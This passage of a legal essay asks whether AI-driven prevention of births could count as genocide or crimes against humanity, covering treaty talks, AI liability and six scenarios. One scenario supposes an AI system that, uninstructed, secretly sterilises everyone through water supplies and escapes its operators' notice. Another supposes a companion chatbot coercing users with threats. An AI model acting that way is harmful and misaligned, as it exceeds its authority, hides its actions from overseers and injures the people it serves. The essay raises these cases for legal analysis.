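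Larry May's theory of crimes against humanity is an obstacle for McKinnon. May thinks that such crimes harm humanity when perpetrators attack people as members of some smaller group, which would exclude an attack on everyone. McKinnon replies that this is the weakest part of his theory. If the violation of people's basic rights is what matters, she sees no reason to require that the victims belong to a smaller group. That seems right, since a theory that excluded an attack on all human beings would need a very good justification.

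McKinnon also considers a humanity that stops having children voluntarily. If most people came to agree with the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which urges people not to reproduce, humanity could be close to extinction within a century. She does not think the childless would be violating anyone's right to security, because that would imply a duty to procreate, which would conflict with their freedom not to. She prefers to treat human security as a public good that we all enjoy together and that institutions have to protect.

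Recklessness would matter in a case of AI-driven depopulation because the people responsible might not have wanted humanity to end, but only ignored a serious danger that it would. A law against omnicide would not apply to them, but a law against postericide might. It could also apply to too many other people, since contraceptives, cities and girls' schools all lower birth rates. A workable offence would need a requirement like the one Greenawalt adopted for genocide, that the conduct be coercive or otherwise wrong in itself. Neither the omnicide proposal nor the postericide proposal has become law.

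### What crimes against humanity cover

The officials who drugged the water would still be guilty of crimes against humanity, which can be committed against "any civilian population", whether or not its members form a protected group. Enforced sterilisation is one of these crimes, and the officials would have sterilised billions of people without their consent. The International Criminal Court can impose a life sentence for this, which is also its maximum for genocide.

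The prosecutor must connect the sterilisations to a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The Akayesu judges held that an attack need not be violent, and could consist of pressure on a population to behave in a certain way, if organised on a massive scale. The International Criminal Court's statute also requires the attack to follow the policy of a state or an organisation. In 2010, most of the judges considering post-election violence in Kenya held that a private organisation qualifies if it is capable of such an attack. Judge Hans-Peter Kaul dissented, arguing that the organisation must resemble a state. On the majority's view, a large company could qualify.

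A charge of persecution is more useful when the victims are one people. Persecution means severely depriving people of fundamental rights because of their group's identity. In its 2007 judgment, the International Court of Justice quoted the Yugoslavia tribunal's view that genocide is an extreme form of persecution, but that persecution requires only discrimination, not a desire to destroy. A ban on marriage within a minority could therefore be persecution even if the government's aims were unclear. But sterilising everyone would not be discriminatory, so a persecution charge has much the same weakness as a genocide charge when the victims are all of humanity.

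Extermination requires killing. The statute includes indirect killing, for instance by withholding food or medicine, but people who are never born have not been killed, so ending humanity only by preventing births would not be extermination.

Just Security's *Strengthening Reproductive Autonomy in the Draft Crimes Against Humanity Treaty* also notes that the statute names forced pregnancy and enforced sterilisation but leaves out forced abortion and forced contraception. A prosecutor would have to treat these as other sexual violence "of comparable gravity" or as other inhumane acts, and the defence could dispute that classification. Publicly inciting others to commit a crime is a separate offence only for genocide. Even if someone were successfully prosecuted for sterilising the whole world, the charges would cover the harm to each living victim and not the end of humanity.

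### The negotiations on a treaty

Crimes against humanity have no treaty of their own like the Genocide Convention. The International Law Commission completed a draft in 2019, and the General Assembly decided in December 2024 to turn it into a treaty. A conference will meet for three weeks in 2028 and another three in 2029, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. Delegates held a first preparatory session in January 2026, and the second is due in April 2027.

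Most states support the proposed treaty on crimes against humanity. Russia, China and a few others delayed the January session with disputes about procedure. According to Just Security's *The Crimes Against Humanity Treaty Advances with First Preparatory Committee*, some states wanted to add reproductive violence, conspiracy and incitement. Germany and Liechtenstein support the treaty but seemed reluctant to add any new crimes, perhaps because every addition gives opponents another reason to stay out.

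Governments had until the end of April 2026 to propose changes to the planned convention on crimes against humanity. Belgium and Colombia asked to add reproductive violence to the clause on sexual crimes. Human rights groups want a broad definition. The one proposed in a declaration in Human Rights Watch's *Advancing Gender Justice in the Crimes Against Humanity Convention* (2026) would cover intentional acts or omissions that violate "a person's reproductive autonomy". That would include forced contraception, forced abortion and perhaps deception about fertility. Because the definition concerns what someone does to individuals, it would not make the ending of a people a crime in itself.

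*Will the Crimes Against Humanity Convention Address Disability?* (Lord, McInnes and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of 64 proposed amendments named disability as a protected category, even though disabled people were among the main victims of twentieth-century sterilisation laws. When the General Assembly's legal committee discussed the treaty again in October 2026, India asked that the treaty cover terrorism and respect national sovereignty (ETV Bharat, *Terrorist Acts Meeting Threshold Should Be Treated As Crimes Against Humanity*, 2026). The wording on births is therefore unlikely to be settled before 2028.

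### Putting an AI system on trial

The Genocide Convention provides for the punishment of "persons". The International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, meaning human beings, so it could not try an AI system, however capable.

The judges at Nuremberg wrote that "crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities". The International Court of Justice has explained that the judges were answering the argument that only states could be responsible. They had no reason to consider anything like AI, so their statement should not be read as a general principle that excludes machines. The obstacle to holding an AI responsible is the present wording of the law, which states could change.

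They would then have to decide whether a machine can have the necessary intent. The International Law Commission described genocidal acts as "conscious, intentional or volitional" by their nature. In a 2010 article on the criminal liability of AI, the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argued that a machine could have even specific intent, since this amounts to having an aim and acting to achieve it. By that standard, a system that pursued the goal of leaving no Danes alive in a century would have specific intent whether or not it was conscious.

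Others doubt that the law should go this way. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch concluded in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that convicting an AI is not incoherent, but that smaller changes to the law on human beings and companies would achieve most of the aims of punishment. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024 that the law treat AI systems as risky agents without intentions, and judge the people who build and use them by whether they took reasonable care. This approach seems more practical, because the authorities can switch off a dangerous system without a trial, and a trial might distract them from the people who could have prevented the harm. But failing to take reasonable care is negligence, and genocide requires intent, so nobody could be convicted of genocide under this standard.

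### Users and developers

The easiest person to convict is a user who wants to destroy a people and uses an AI system to prevent births among them. Legally, he is in the same position as someone who uses poison. He might leave better evidence of his intent than most perpetrators do, because he has to tell the AI system what he wants.

Holding him responsible is harder if he gave the system a more ordinary goal, such as reducing a province's spending on schools, and the system sterilised people to achieve it. At first he intends neither the sterilisations nor the end of a people. If he learns what is happening and keeps the system running, he may be guilty of enforced sterilisation as a crime against humanity, because knowing the consequences is generally enough for that crime. On the view most courts take, he would still not be guilty of genocide unless he also came to want the people to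 disappear.

A developer who sells a general-purpose system will usually know nothing about such plans. The Yugoslavia tribunal convicted General Krstić of aiding genocide because he knew of others' intent and helped them anyway. The same reasoning would apply to a company's managers if a government told the company its plans and they kept supplying the system. The International Criminal Court's statute is more favourable to them, since it requires that someone who aids a crime act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and they could argue that they acted only for profit.

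That court could not try the company itself. In 1998, delegates discussed allowing it to try companies but failed to agree. Some national courts can try them. In January 2024, France's highest court upheld a charge of complicity in crimes against humanity against the cement company Lafarge, over payments to armed groups in Syria. The draft treaty on crimes against humanity would require states to make companies liable where appropriate, though states could choose between criminal, civil and administrative liability.

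In many realistic cases nobody would be guilty. Engineers might build a system for one purpose and managers sell it for another, and the harm might result from what millions of users do with it. Lawyers who study autonomous weapons have long worried about similar gaps in responsibility. Rebecca Crootof's 2016 article *War Torts* proposed that states should have to pay for serious harm that such weapons cause, even if no individual is to blame.

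### When a state is responsible

A state can commit genocide, but its responsibility is not criminal. The International Court of Justice held in 2007 that the Convention binds states not to commit genocide through their own organs or through anyone whose acts the law attributes to them. A state that breaches this duty has further obligations, such as making reparation. It can be held responsible even if no court has convicted an individual, because leaders who are still in power may be beyond the reach of any prosecutor.

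If a ministry used an AI system to run a birth-control programme, its government could hardly avoid responsibility by blaming the software, because using the system would be the ministry's own conduct. But the ICJ would still need proof of an intent to destroy a protected group. If officials had that intent, the case would be no different from one without AI. If only the system had such a goal, the court would have to decide whether a machine's goal can count as the state's intent, which it has not held in any judgment so far.

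### The duty to prevent genocide

States also have a duty to prevent genocide by others, even if they have no intent to destroy a group themselves. The International Court of Justice found that Serbia breached this duty over Srebrenica. The court held that Serbia had close political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serb forces, and that its leaders must have seen a serious risk of genocide once those forces decided to take the town. Yet Serbia had not shown that it did anything to prevent the massacre. Wesley Clark, an American general, testified that President Slobodan Milošević had told him of the Bosnian Serb commander, "I warned him not to do this, but he didn't listen to me". Milošević denied saying this.

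A state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but it does not have to succeed. How much it must do depends mainly on how far it can influence the people involved, and it may act only within international law. It cannot excuse inaction by arguing that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. The duty begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, but the state can be held responsible for failing in that duty only if genocide or a related offence, such as conspiracy or attempt, takes place. Akin notes that the court confirmed in the Myanmar case that a state may not wait until the genocide is complete before acting.

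This last point is especially important for births, because a people without children takes most of a century to disappear, while a massacre may be over in days, as it was at Srebrenica. Since the genocidal act is complete once someone imposes the measures, another state could breach its duty by doing nothing in the first year. The greatest duty would probably fall on the governments of countries where an AI company has its offices and data centres, since they can inspect it, take it to court or shut it down.

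But the risk must be a risk of *genocide*, which requires specific intent. If births collapse because a company sells a product that people prefer to family life, and nobody intends any people to die out, this duty never arises. It probably doesn't arise either if an AI system pursues that outcome with no human behind it. The court spoke of preventing "persons or groups" from committing genocide, and a machine is neither in the usual sense. A government could then have a duty under this Convention to stop a militia from sterilising a people, but not to stop software from doing the same. Any duty to stop the software would have to come from human rights treaties, which do not require specific intent.

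The new treaty could close part of this gap. Pezzano (2026), in *The collective dimension of the obligation to prevent crimes against humanity*, explains that the International Law Commission based the draft's duty to prevent on the ICJ's approach in Bosnia's case. Colombia and Brazil want to strengthen the duty by adding an explicit due diligence standard. Japan and Nigeria have proposed deleting the general paragraph on the duty, Japan because it thinks other articles already cover the matter. Iran's wording would let each state decide whether to cooperate with others. If the duty survives in its present form, a government would have to act against an organisation that was systematically sterilising people in secret, even if no one could show that the organisation intended to destroy a particular group.

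## How the law would treat six ways AI could end births

The table below applies the law to six ways AI could reduce or end births. No court has ruled on any of them. In the last column, "authority" means courts or the International Law Commission have stated the deciding rule. "Inference" means the verdict extends existing rules to facts that nobody seems to have tested.

| Case | Imposed measure? | Protected group? | Intent to destroy it? | Who could be responsible? | Other crime or right | Genocide? |
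|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An AI system, acting alone, secretly makes everyone infertile | Very probably | No, only humanity as a whole | Only a machine's aim | Nobody, unless people knowingly let it continue | Enforced sterilisation, if people are responsible | No, for lack of a protected group (inference) |
| 2. A government bans births and uses AI workers instead | Yes | Yes, its own nation | Only if it wants the nation to end | Ministers, officials, the state | Right to found a family; inhumane acts | Possibly; intent decides (inference) |
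| 3. A government uses AI to force down one minority's births | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it wants the minority to disappear | Ministers, officials, the state | Persecution; enforced sterilisation | Yes, if the intent is proved (authority) |
| 4. AI companions and an easier life lower births everywhere, unintentionally | No | No | No | Probably nobody | Consumer and child protection | No, because nothing is imposed (authority on voluntary programmes) |
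| 5. A developer spreads the same products to end humanity | Not without threats or serious deceit | No | Only to end humanity | The developer, for lesser offences | Consumer protection; fraud | No, because nothing is imposed (inference) |
| 6. A majority votes to stop having children and binds the minority | Yes | Depends on whom the law is meant to end | Depends on the same thing | Lawmakers and officials | Right to found a family; perhaps persecution | Usually not; the group decides (inference) |

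### An AI system that acts alone

Suppose an AI system runs waterworks in every country and adds a compound to the water that makes people permanently infertile. Nobody told it to do this, and its operators don't notice for two years.

Nobody agreed to take the compound, so there is a strong argument that the measure was imposed. The charge of genocide still fails, because the Convention probably does not protect humanity as a whole. If the system had sterilised only Danes, the victims would belong to a protected group, but there would still be no human to put on trial.

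That changes if people learn what is happening and let it continue. Company directors who discovered the compound and said nothing to avoid a scandal might be guilty of enforced sterilisation, although a prosecutor would have to show that a cover-up amounts to a policy of attacking civilians. Governments could also be at fault, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty most states have joined, requires them to take reasonable steps to protect people from abuses by private companies. A state that never inspected the system could have breached this duty even if it meant no harm.

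A human decision could even lead to genocide later. If chemists found a cure and a government gave it to everyone except one minority, which it hoped would die out, there would be human perpetrators, a protected group and an intent to destroy it. The only doubtful element would be whether withholding a cure "imposes" a measure. It probably does if the law forbids members of the minority to obtain the cure, since a ban would prevent births much as a marriage ban does. The argument is weaker if the government merely sends too few doses.

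### A government that no longer needs children

Most governments have wanted more people, since people pay taxes and serve in armies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments' dependence on their citizens has protected those citizens. It cites states that live off oil revenue and so have less need to respond to their people. If AI systems did most of the work, and the police and army needed few human recruits, other governments might come to resemble these states.

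Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests a motive for a state to ban births, though they do not discuss births. The state pays for many years of a child's schooling and normally recovers the money in taxes when the child grows up and works. If machines do the work, the state never gets that money back.

A legal ban on births is an imposed measure, as the convictions of Greifelt and Eichmann show. The citizens of a country are a national group. Article II does not require the perpetrators to belong to a different group, but there are few precedents for treating crimes against one's own group as genocide. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of well over a million Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, most of them from the Khmer majority. When a UN-backed tribunal convicted two surviving leaders of genocide in 2018, the convictions concerned only the Vietnamese and Cham minorities. The tribunal treated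 the crimes against the majority as crimes against humanity.

Whether the ban counts as genocide therefore depends on intent. Officials who paused births for ten years to save money on schools would not be aiming to destroy the nation. A permanent ban is harder to explain that way, but the officials might still say that they wanted only the savings. One could test this claim by asking where the savings come from. If they come from having no children to teach, the officials need only intend to prevent births. But if the officials are also counting on the land and food that will become available once the people are gone, their plan includes the end of the nation.

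A government's response to couples who try to leave would also be evidence of its intent. If it stops them at the border for fear that they will have children, it seems to want the nation to end, whereas a government that lets them emigrate and have families abroad may not care whether the nation continues elsewhere.

If the officials are indifferent, they know that the nation will disappear and accept this as a side effect. Their guilt then depends on whether genocide requires a purpose to destroy the group or only knowledge that it will be destroyed. Most courts would acquit them of genocide, but they would probably be guilty under Greenawalt's test, because the ban is coercive, it targets members of a national group, and they know it will end the group.

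Whatever the officials intend, the ban violates the right to found a family, which the International Covenant also protects. The Human Rights Committee, the body that monitors the Covenant, said in 1990 that family planning policies must not be discriminatory or compulsory. If the officials enforced the ban with mass sterilisations or abortions, they could also be guilty of crimes against humanity.

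### One minority's births

The third government links clinic records, pharmacy purchases and phone locations. An AI system then flags each woman from one minority who may be pregnant, and the police take her to a clinic for an abortion. Governments have forced women to have abortions before, but an AI system could check millions of women every day without an informer in every village.

Every element except intent is easy to prove. The government uses force, the minority is a protected group, and a court can try the officials who run the programme because they are human. The case would be much weaker if the system only showed couples advertisements for small families, since persuasion is probably not an imposed measure.

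The AI system may also help to prove intent, because somebody has to give it a target. If officials want to keep the minority at its present size, they might set the target at about 2.1 births per woman. A target of zero, with no end date, would be strong evidence that they want the minority to disappear. The system also needs a way to choose which women to target. If its settings include an ethnic category, it is obvious that the women are chosen by ethnicity. If officials use a substitute for ethnicity, such as the language on a woman's phone, a court would have to ask why they chose it.

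A government using AI to prevent births in one minority is the clearest genocide in the table, although it is the smallest in scale. A minority of one million with steady numbers has about 12,500 births a year, while about 130 million babies are born worldwide, so secretly making everyone infertile would prevent about ten thousand times as many births. But the definition of genocide requires an aim against a particular group, and the number of births prevented is mainly relevant as evidence of that aim. Here the targeting is visible because other peoples in the same country go on having children. Apart from its use of AI, the drafters of the 1948 Genocide Convention would have recognised the programme, and there is no need to decide whether humanity is a protected group or whether a machine can have intent.

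The Myanmar judgment is good authority for this verdict, but if a programme involved no massacres, a court would need other proof of intent, such as the target set in the software. Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict* notes that the judgment binds only Gambia and Myanmar, though later judges may find its reasoning persuasive.

The timing of the Myanmar case also matters, because births prevented now cannot always be made up later. A woman who was 38 when Gambia sued was 45 when the court gave judgment. But the court can issue interim orders long before it gives judgment. In January 2020, according to Rohingya Vision's *UN Court Indicates Provisional Measures*, it unanimously ordered Myanmar to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts, such as imposing measures intended to prevent births. For a minority whose women are losing their childbearing years, such an order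 might help more than a final judgment.

The remedies are also limited. Human Rights Watch reports that Myanmar must allow and facilitate the safe return of the Rohingya. According to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), Myanmar must also propose compensation where restitution cannot fully repair the harm. A government that has prevented births could lift the restrictions and pay for fertility treatment, but it could not give a woman of 50 the children she would have had at 30.

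### AI companions that nobody designed to end births

The fourth case is the only one that requires no decision to reduce births. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism that could lead to this case, though they do not apply it to births. Few people can get as much affection, patience and understanding as they want from other people, while AI companions can supply all three cheaply. Companies profit when customers keep using these companions, and some users campaign against the stigma of loving a machine. As more of social life moves to AI systems, people who avoid them lose touch with what others are doing. Each person may have a good reason for each step, but fewer couples may form and fewer children may be born as a result.

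Kulveit and colleagues also argue that AI could remove a limit on harmful cultures. In the past, a way of life that badly damaged a community tended to disappear along with it. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have a handful. If AI systems create and spread culture, a childless way of life could go on attracting people even as its human followers die out. The grandchildren of the reluctant minority who keep having large families would grow up with the same companions as everyone else and might make the same choices.

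Births could also fall because couples decide they cannot afford a child. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outcompete people for land and energy, making necessities unaffordable. This would be a serious hardship, but it would be an imposed measure only if someone had arranged it to prevent births.

All this depends on a long chain of events. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The scenario for births also assumes that people do not change course when they notice schools closing. Governments have already begun to react. The News International's *China targets AI companion chatbots as birth rates crisis deepens* (2026) reports that new Chinese rules forbid companion chatbots from encouraging deep emotional dependence and ban virtual relationships with minors. China's population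 fell in 2025 for the fourth year running. In Newsbomb's Greek news report *«Δεν θέλω παιδιά, έχω σχέση με ένα chatbot»*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that Beijing worries about chatbots drawing people away from marriage, though this worry does not show that chatbots have that effect.

### Evidence from AI companions

No published study appears to have measured whether people who use AI companions have fewer children. The available studies are about loneliness and relationships, and most lasted a few weeks.

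In the largest of these experiments, 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found that they became slightly less lonely on average but also spent less time socialising with people. The experiment had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. The heaviest users were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. But participants chose how much to use it, and people who were already becoming isolated may have used it more.

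*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had a better comparison. Its 183 participants either chatted with Replika, a popular AI companion, or played word games for three weeks. On average, the chatbot made no significant difference to their social health or relationships. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This is some evidence that AI companions don't inevitably replace relationships with other people, but three weeks is too short to show whether they would lead people to give up on marriage.

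People who fall in love with a chatbot may behave differently from volunteers asked to use one for a study. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The participants felt better and learned social skills, but some compared the relationship to a drug they could not quit and had less interest in romance with people. Others expected more of future partners and were more confident about waiting for someone who would treat them well. That might delay having children or lead to a better marriage, but 16 participants are too few to show which is more common.

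*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Only 1.1 per cent of the posts explicitly reported replacing human relationships, while 72.1 per cent came from people who were single or did not mention a partner. Most of these users do not seem to have left anyone for an AI, but single people who stop looking for a partner have no relationship to replace, and their choice might reduce births just as much.

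*The Impacts of Digital Technology on Human Relationships* (2026), a report by the conservative American think tank EPPC, warns that AI chatbots threaten marriage and fertility. By the report's own figures, the American marriage rate fell from 9.8 per 1,000 people in 1990 to 6.5 in 2018 and 6.1 in 2023. Most of that fall came before convincing chatbots became widely available, at the end of the period.

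### What smartphones may have done to births

The closest evidence on births themselves comes from an older product, the iPhone, which Americans could use only with the phone company AT&T from 2007 to early 2011. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) compares 914 counties where AT&T covered more than 90 per cent of people with 1,399 where it covered less than 10 per cent. It estimates that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5 to 8 per cent among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2 to 6.6 per cent among those aged 20 to 24. It concludes that the iPhone explains between a third and a half of the fall in American fertility from 2007 to 2011. The paper finds no such effect from the networks of Verizon and Sprint, rivals that did not yet sell the iPhone.

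This working paper has not been peer reviewed, and the health researcher Jennifer Dowd is not convinced by it. In *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, Dowd (2026) points out that AT&T had built its network mainly in richer and more urban counties, which the 2008 recession may have affected differently. One of the two statistical methods relied on so few comparable places that its control group was equivalent to only 77 counties. Only 12 or 13 per cent of people aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone in 2011.

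Dowd's last point is especially strong. If only owners changed their behaviour, owning an iPhone would have had to cut births among young women by a quarter to a half. Ownership was probably higher in the covered counties, and one person's phone can also affect a partner, but that is still a large effect for a phone that could do much less than today's. The result is better treated as a reason to study AI companions than as a forecast of their effects.

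Even the higher estimates fall far short of an end to births. American women now have about 1.6 children on average. A further fall of 8 per cent would bring this to about 1.47, and each generation would be 70 per cent as large as the last instead of 76 per cent. After ten generations, or roughly three centuries, the country would have less than half the births it would otherwise have had. To end humanity, AI companions would need to have a much larger effect that lasted for generations.

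### Why the fourth case is not genocide

Even if the effect were that large and births everywhere fell to zero, this would not be genocide, though the outcome could be the same as if an AI system had secretly made everyone infertile. Nobody has imposed a measure on people who prefer an AI companion to a family, and the International Law Commission excluded even voluntary state programmes to reduce births. Nor has anyone targeted a protected group or tried to destroy one. *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026), a ProMarket article by one of the iPhone study's authors, says that "a consumer product did it by accident". If that is right, the accident may have harmed a country without being a crime against it.

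The difference between the two cases is clearer if people take the machines' place. Someone who secretly sterilised the world would be acting on people's bodies without their consent, and would be guilty of crimes against humanity. If people instead gave up on having children because they preferred the company of their friends, nobody would have committed a crime, and any couple could still decide to have a child next year.

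There may also be no particular person or company to blame. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that arises from many systems acting together. A company might break consumer law, or rules that protect children, without being responsible for a worldwide fall in births. Governments could regulate companion apps, as China has, but human rights limit how they can respond. The treaty on discrimination against women gives women the same right as men to decide freely how many children to have, so a state would violate that right if it banned contraception to stop births from falling, as it would if it banned births.

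### A developer with a hidden purpose

In the fifth case, the founder of a company that makes AI companions believes humanity should end. She designs her product to keep lonely people from looking for partners and records this purpose in her diary. Her customers use it as they would if her only motive were profit.

The diary proves that she intended to end humanity, but the product is still not an imposed measure, because people choose it. That would be true even if she released it only in the language of a small nation that she wanted to disappear. She could not be guilty of attempted genocide either, because the act she attempted was not genocide.

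A prosecutor might reply that the customers did not really choose, since she hid her purpose from them, and compare them to the women in Greenland who did not know that a doctor had fitted them with a contraceptive coil. But the customers know that they are talking to a machine and can stop. They do not know why she built it, but buyers are rarely told a seller's motives, and that does not usually make a purchase involuntary. The prosecutor would have a better argument if she had research showing that most users never formed a family and told them the opposite. Even then, each customer would have decided not to look for a partner, so the deceit would probably be a matter for consumer law.

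Pressure is a more promising argument than secrecy. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps used manipulative messages, such as guilt trips, when users tried to say goodbye. Making someone feel guilty is hardly the kind of coercion the drafters had in mind. But a companion that threatened to publish a woman's private messages if she married would be coercing her by any ordinary standard. The founder could be guilty of genocide if she had programmed it to do this to members of one nation in order to end that nation. No court has considered a threat from a chatbot, but there is no obvious reason to treat it differently from a threat in a letter.

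If she only persuades people not to have children, the proposed crime of omnicide might cover her, since she intends to destroy humanity. The crime would need to be defined carefully to avoid punishing anyone who publicly argues against having children.

### A majority that binds the minority

In the last case, 70 per cent of a country's voters decide that nobody should have more children and that AI systems should inherit the land. The law applies to everyone, including the 30 per cent who voted against it, and the authorities sterilise anyone who breaks it.

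The vote does not make the measure voluntary for people who voted against it or were too young to vote. It may not even remain voluntary for those who voted for it, since a woman who supports the law at 25 may want a child at 32. The Human Rights Committee's objection to compulsory family planning applies equally whether the law is passed by referendum or imposed by decree.

Whether this is genocide depends on whom the law is meant to end. If the voters think that machines should replace human beings, and would have voted the same way in any other country, they are not trying to end their own nation as such. But if they want that particular nation to disappear, for example because they are ashamed of its past, forcing the remaining 30 per cent to comply could be genocide, even though the perpetrators belong to the group. A court might still be reluctant to convict people of destroying their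 own nation.

Voters would be hard to prosecute in any event, because a secret ballot hides how each person voted. The more likely defendants are the politicians who drafted the law, the ministers who enforced it and the doctors who carried out the operations. Popular support would not excuse them, because the Convention covers elected rulers too. Enforced sterilisation could also be a crime against humanity, regardless of why people voted for it.

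Persecution might apply as well. The International Criminal Court's statute protects more kinds of groups from persecution than from genocide, including political and cultural ones. A law that bans everyone's births does not in itself single anyone out, but the police might concentrate on communities that campaign against it. Members of those communities could then be victims of persecution even if no shared nationality or religion set them apart.

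The law would come closest to genocide if most of the 30 per cent belonged to one religious community and the majority passed the law because they wanted that community to die out. It would then be much like a ban on one minority's births, even though the majority had accepted the same rule for themselves.
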